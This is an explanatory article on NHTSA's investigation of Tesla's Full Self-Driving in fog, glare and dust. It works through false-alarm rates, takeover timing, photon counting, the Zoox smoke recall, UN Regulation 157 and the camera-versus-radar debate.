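### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if the condition it looks for is rare. As an illustration, suppose visibility is degraded in one minute of every 1,000. The detector gives an alarm in 99% of degraded minutes (its sensitivity) and in 1% of clear ones. Over 100,000 minutes of driving, the alarms are as follows:

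| | Degraded minutes | Clear minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Driving time | 100 | 99,900 |
| Minutes with an alarm | 99 | 999 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are correct. Somebody who drives an hour a day would get a false alarm every day or two and a correct one about every 17 days. In practice, false alarms would probably cluster, for instance on a road that faces the evening sun, so the driver might have fewer separate interruptions than this suggests. The driver would still have good reason to start ignoring the alarms.

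If a higher threshold cut the false alarm rate to 0.1% and the sensitivity to 80%, about 44% of the alarms would be correct, but the detector would miss 20 of the 100 degraded minutes instead of one. The best threshold also depends on the place and season. In a valley that is foggy 10% of the time, 92% of the original detector's alarms would be correct.

NHTSA asks for details of every FSD update since April 2023 that reduced false detections of poor visibility or the unnecessary braking they caused. It also asks whether the detector missed more real cases of poor visibility after those updates.

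### From a red alert to a yellow one

According to NHTSA's letter, in 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. The agency asks why Tesla made these changes and whether it studied their effect on drivers' ability to notice and respond to the alert.

One reasonable explanation could be that most of the alerts were false, so the chime annoyed drivers and taught them to ignore it. But a silent yellow message helps only drivers who look at the screen, and someone who trusts FSD enough to look away from the road may not be looking at the screen either.

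A compromise would be to use two thresholds. At the lower one, the car would show a yellow message, slow down slightly and leave a larger gap to the vehicle ahead. At the higher one, it would sound a chime and prompt the driver to take over. False alarms at the lower threshold could still surprise the driver behind, because the car would slow down for no visible reason.

### Five seconds in fog

The alert also has to leave enough time for the driver to take over. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) in fog that limits the view to 100 m. A lorry has stopped in its lane, and FSD does not detect it. The detector gives an alert just as the lorry comes within 100 m. If the driver needs five seconds to look up, understand the situation and take control, the car will hit the lorry first, after 3.3 seconds.

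An attentive driver might react in 1.5 seconds, or 45 m. Braking hard, at 7 m/s², then takes another 64 m, which makes 109 m in total. The car is therefore too fast for the fog whoever is driving, and an alert alone can't solve the problem. The highest speed v at which a driver who needs five seconds could still stop within the view follows from

5v + v² / 14 = 100

which gives about 16 m/s, or 58 km/h. Unless the driver is already slowing down, the software has to reduce the speed as well as warn.

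The driver has more time to respond if the vehicle ahead is moving. If it travels at 20 m/s, the gap closes at 10 m/s, so the car takes ten seconds to close a gap of 100 m. An alert when the fog begins would leave enough time, but one immediately before the crash would not.

Sometimes the software could warn the driver before visibility gets worse. Fog often thickens gradually, so the detector could respond as visibility starts to fall. For glare, the car can calculate the sun's position from the time, location and heading, and slow down before a bend that faces the sun. This prediction would not depend on the cameras, but it would need a weather report to account for clouds.

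How quickly people take over also depends on whether they are paying attention. Tesla's main check is a cabin camera that tracks the driver's face and eyes. Digital Trends reports that, according to Tesla's manual, this monitoring doesn't activate if the driver wears sunglasses that hide the eyes. Low sun could therefore impair the front cameras and also prevent driver monitoring by leading the driver to put on such sunglasses. The car can also check for hands on the steering wheel, but holding the wheel doesn't prove that the driver is watching the road.

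NHTSA suspects that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD had reached its limits or that they needed to intervene. In its letter, the agency asks whether 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, are accurate. Tesla claims in one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and Musk writes in another that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes these claims has less reason to take over in poor visibility.

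### Counting photons

On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said a new capability called "direct photon-counting" eliminates degradation from glare. Tesla has not published enough detail for outsiders to check this, but the capability could plausibly help.

A camera's software normally compresses the light measurements from each pixel into a picture with fewer brightness levels, which can turn a bright area plain white. A 12-bit sensor, for example, distinguishes 4,096 levels, while an 8-bit picture has 256. If the network receives the original measurements, it can use differences that the compression removed, and might detect a car that is invisible in the white area of the picture.

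This works only if the raw data still contain the difference. In an example with invented numbers, a pixel showing the car collects 1,000 photons and one showing the road collects 1,200. Random variation in each count is roughly its square root, here about 33, so the difference of 200 is six times the noise. If sunlight scattered by a dirty windscreen adds 20,000 photons to each pixel, the difference is still 200, but the noise rises to about 145, so the difference is only 1.4 times the noise. Averaging many neighbouring pixels would recover some of the contrast for a large object such as a lorry, but less for a distant pedestrian. If each pixel can hold only 10,000 photons' worth of charge, both fill up and the difference is lost.

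Photon counting therefore seems likely to reduce glare problems, but that is a much weaker claim than saying it "eliminates" them. It would also help less in thick fog or dust, which block much of the light from the vehicle ahead before it reaches the camera. NHTSA has asked for Tesla's tests, a list of the cars that have the capability, and an assessment of whether it would have improved detection in each crash.

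### Tesla's reply

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), Tesla asked for six more weeks on eight of the 24 requests, and NHTSA extended the deadline for those eight to 23 September. They include the requests about photon counting, the individual crashes and the reduction of false alarms. The answers about the detector's training data and the yellow alert were still due in August.

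None of these answers appears to be public. That would fit Tesla's request, earlier in the case, to keep an entire response confidential, which is recorded in NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Tesla has argued that releasing its explanations of how FSD works would cause substantial competitive harm. That may be true of the software's design, but it is a weaker argument for withholding error counts, which outsiders need to judge the detector. In October 2026, Digital Trends still described the case as an engineering analysis, so NHTSA has neither confirmed a defect nor cleared the system.

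### A driverless car in heavy smoke

Amazon-owned Zoox runs robotaxis with no driver to warn. On 20 June 2026, one of its cars drove into heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene. It braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped. The Next Web's *Amazon's Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* places the incident in Las Vegas. The car had no passengers, and nobody was hurt.

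Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers all 105 vehicles running the software, which Zoox had used since April. It describes the defect as a possible failure to detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly at emergency scenes. At one such scene, nobody had blocked the road with cones when a Zoox vehicle arrived. After it stopped, a remote employee guided it backwards out, and the emergency crew then put out cones.

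Zoox first took extra measures to keep its cars away from active fires, according to an earlier version of its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), filed on 8 July. These measures reduce the risk without improving the detector, but they depend on Zoox learning of a fire before its cars reach it. On 15 July, Zoox installed new software that improves smoke detection. It could update the whole fleet in a day because it owns every car. It has published no test results for the new software.

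The report does not state the cause. Zoox's cars have lidar and radar as well as cameras, so a lack of sensor types is unlikely to be the cause. The software may have filtered out the smoke. Smoke and the steam above manhole covers both reflect laser pulses, and a city car has to be able to drive through steam. A program that discards such reflections to avoid braking for steam could also discard the first signs of a fire. The first ispace lander failed in a similar way when its filter for faulty readings rejected a correct one.

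Zoox says this is the only event of its kind it has found. But Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that a week earlier the head of NHTSA had described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency workers. *Zoox Issues Software Recall Because Its Robotaxis May Be Confused By Smoke* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the NHTSA head called such failures a "functional insufficiency", a term from ISO 21448, the standard that covers poor performance without a malfunction.

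Tesla will have to solve the same problem in its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals and began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). If the car's detector recognises fog too late, an alert won't help because there is no driver to take over. NHTSA is examining how Tesla certified the Cybercab, but that inquiry is separate from the visibility case.

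### What the UN rules require

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, applies to systems that drive a car in its lane on motorway-type roads while the driver does something else. European countries and Japan use it, but the United States does not. It originally allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, which a later amendment raised to 130 km/h. Its requirements cover most of the problems in the Tesla case:

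- **Self-checks.** The system must check itself for failures and confirm its performance at all times. The regulation's example is that, since the car started, the system has detected at least one object at or beyond its declared range.
- **Wear.** The manufacturer must provide evidence that wear and ageing won't reduce the sensors' performance below the required minimum during the life of the vehicle.
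- **Poor visibility.** The system must detect conditions that shorten its range and compensate for them, for instance by slowing down, handing over control or refusing to start.
- **Takeover.** The system asks the driver to take over and must make the request more insistent within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car begins to stop by itself, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. After a severe failure, it may begin at once.

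The car normally stops in its lane with its hazard lights on, braking at a target of no more than 4 m/s². This puts it in a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that an automated vehicle enters when it cannot continue safely.

The ten seconds are compatible with the fog example because the system has to keep driving during that time and can stop for an obstacle within its range without the driver's help. At 60 km/h, a car covers 167 m in ten seconds, and the regulation requires a forward range of only 46 m, but braking at 4 m/s² takes about 35 m. This depends on the range still being what the manufacturer declared, which is why the self-check matters.

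The example self-check is fairly weak, though. Detecting a distant lorry at noon doesn't prove that the sensors will work in fog an hour later, and on an empty road there may be nothing distant to detect. A system would need to repeat the check throughout the drive, as with the short-term memory check that Borth and colleagues propose.

Regulation 157 does not apply to FSD (Supervised), because the driver has to keep watching the road. Regulation 171 covers this kind of driver assistance and leaves responsibility with the driver. Digital Trends reports that the Dutch regulator gave FSD provisional approval in April 2026 and that an EU-wide vote will come in December at the earliest.

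UN working groups have also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems, including those in driverless cars. The draft would require manufacturers to present a safety case, a documented argument with evidence that the system is safe enough, and then monitor their vehicles in use. If nobody in the vehicle can take over, the system would have to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. China published its own mandatory standard in July 2026, which takes effect a year later and includes tests by outside organisations. In the United States, Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke* reports that NHTSA wants to finalise competency standards for automated vehicles before President Trump's term ends.

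Stopping is not always the safest choice. The Zoox car stopped inside a fire scene, where it could have blocked a fire engine. A car that stops in its lane in thick fog may be hit from behind by a driver who also can't see far enough. The choice of a minimal risk condition has to take location into account, which is hard when the vehicle is stopping because it can't observe its surroundings. Remote staff can help, as they did for Zoox, but in heavy smoke they may have little more information than the car's software had.

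### Cameras alone or more sensors

Musk has argued that people drive with their eyes, so a car should be able to drive with cameras. When Tesla dropped radar, he wrote that "vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio), according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. Critics reply that radar waves pass through fog and dust that block light, and that radar directly measures the distance and relative speed of the vehicle ahead.

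Musk's claim about noise may well be true of the radar software Tesla had at the time. In an invented example, the camera's distance estimate has a typical error of 4 m, the radar's has a typical error of 10 m, and the errors are independent. If the program uses these figures, it gives the radar a weight of 16/116, or 14%, and the combined error is 3.7 m, slightly better than the camera alone. If it uses 1 m for the radar's error instead, it gives the radar a weight of 94%, and the combined error rises to 9.4 m. Adding a sensor can make the estimate worse, but only if the program overestimates the sensor's accuracy. Better estimates of the radar's error would fix this without removing the radar. In fog, where the camera's error may be far greater than 4 m, the radar should get much more weight.

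The comparison with human eyes is less convincing in poor visibility. People also crash in fog and glare, so cameras that matched human eyesight would still have a problem that another sensor might reduce. Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp* reports that Musk has acknowledged that cameras have difficulty with small animals on dark roads.

Some of the evidence against Tesla is weaker than it first appears. NHTSA's letter refers to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to what Tesla knew about the limits of cameras. The title is suggestive, but the document isn't public and may describe a few cases in which radar helped without concluding that the cars needed it. Electrek reports that Tesla's own engineers advised against removing radar, which shows that people inside the company disagreed but doesn't establish who was right.

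The crashes don't settle the question either, because NHTSA has not compared these cars with similar cars that use radar. Radar would probably have helped most when FSD lost track of a moving vehicle ahead, because moving vehicles give a clear echo. Radar is less reliable for stationary vehicles. Simple car radars often ignore stationary echoes because bridges and road signs produce so many of them.

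A car with more sensors also needs software that can cope when one fails, and several of the camera and lidar networks could not. The Zoox car entered the smoke even though it had several types of sensor.

The case is stronger for checking the cameras with a second type of sensor, even one that plays little part in steering. If the radar reports a vehicle moving 80 m ahead and the camera software finds nothing there, one of them is wrong. The program can slow the car without knowing which, just as the repaired 737 MAX can respond to a disagreement between its two vanes without knowing which is wrong. Radar can produce false echoes, so this check would cause some unnecessary slowing, and Tesla would have to count those cases too. But fog and glare would be much less likely to disable both the radar and the cameras than to disable two programs that use the same cameras.

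A direct test would be fairly simple. Engineers could follow other vehicles through real fog, dust and low sun in cars with both sensors, and record the distance at which each sensor first detects the vehicle ahead. They could then measure how many missed vehicles the radar check reveals, how many seconds of warning it adds and how often it slows the car unnecessarily.
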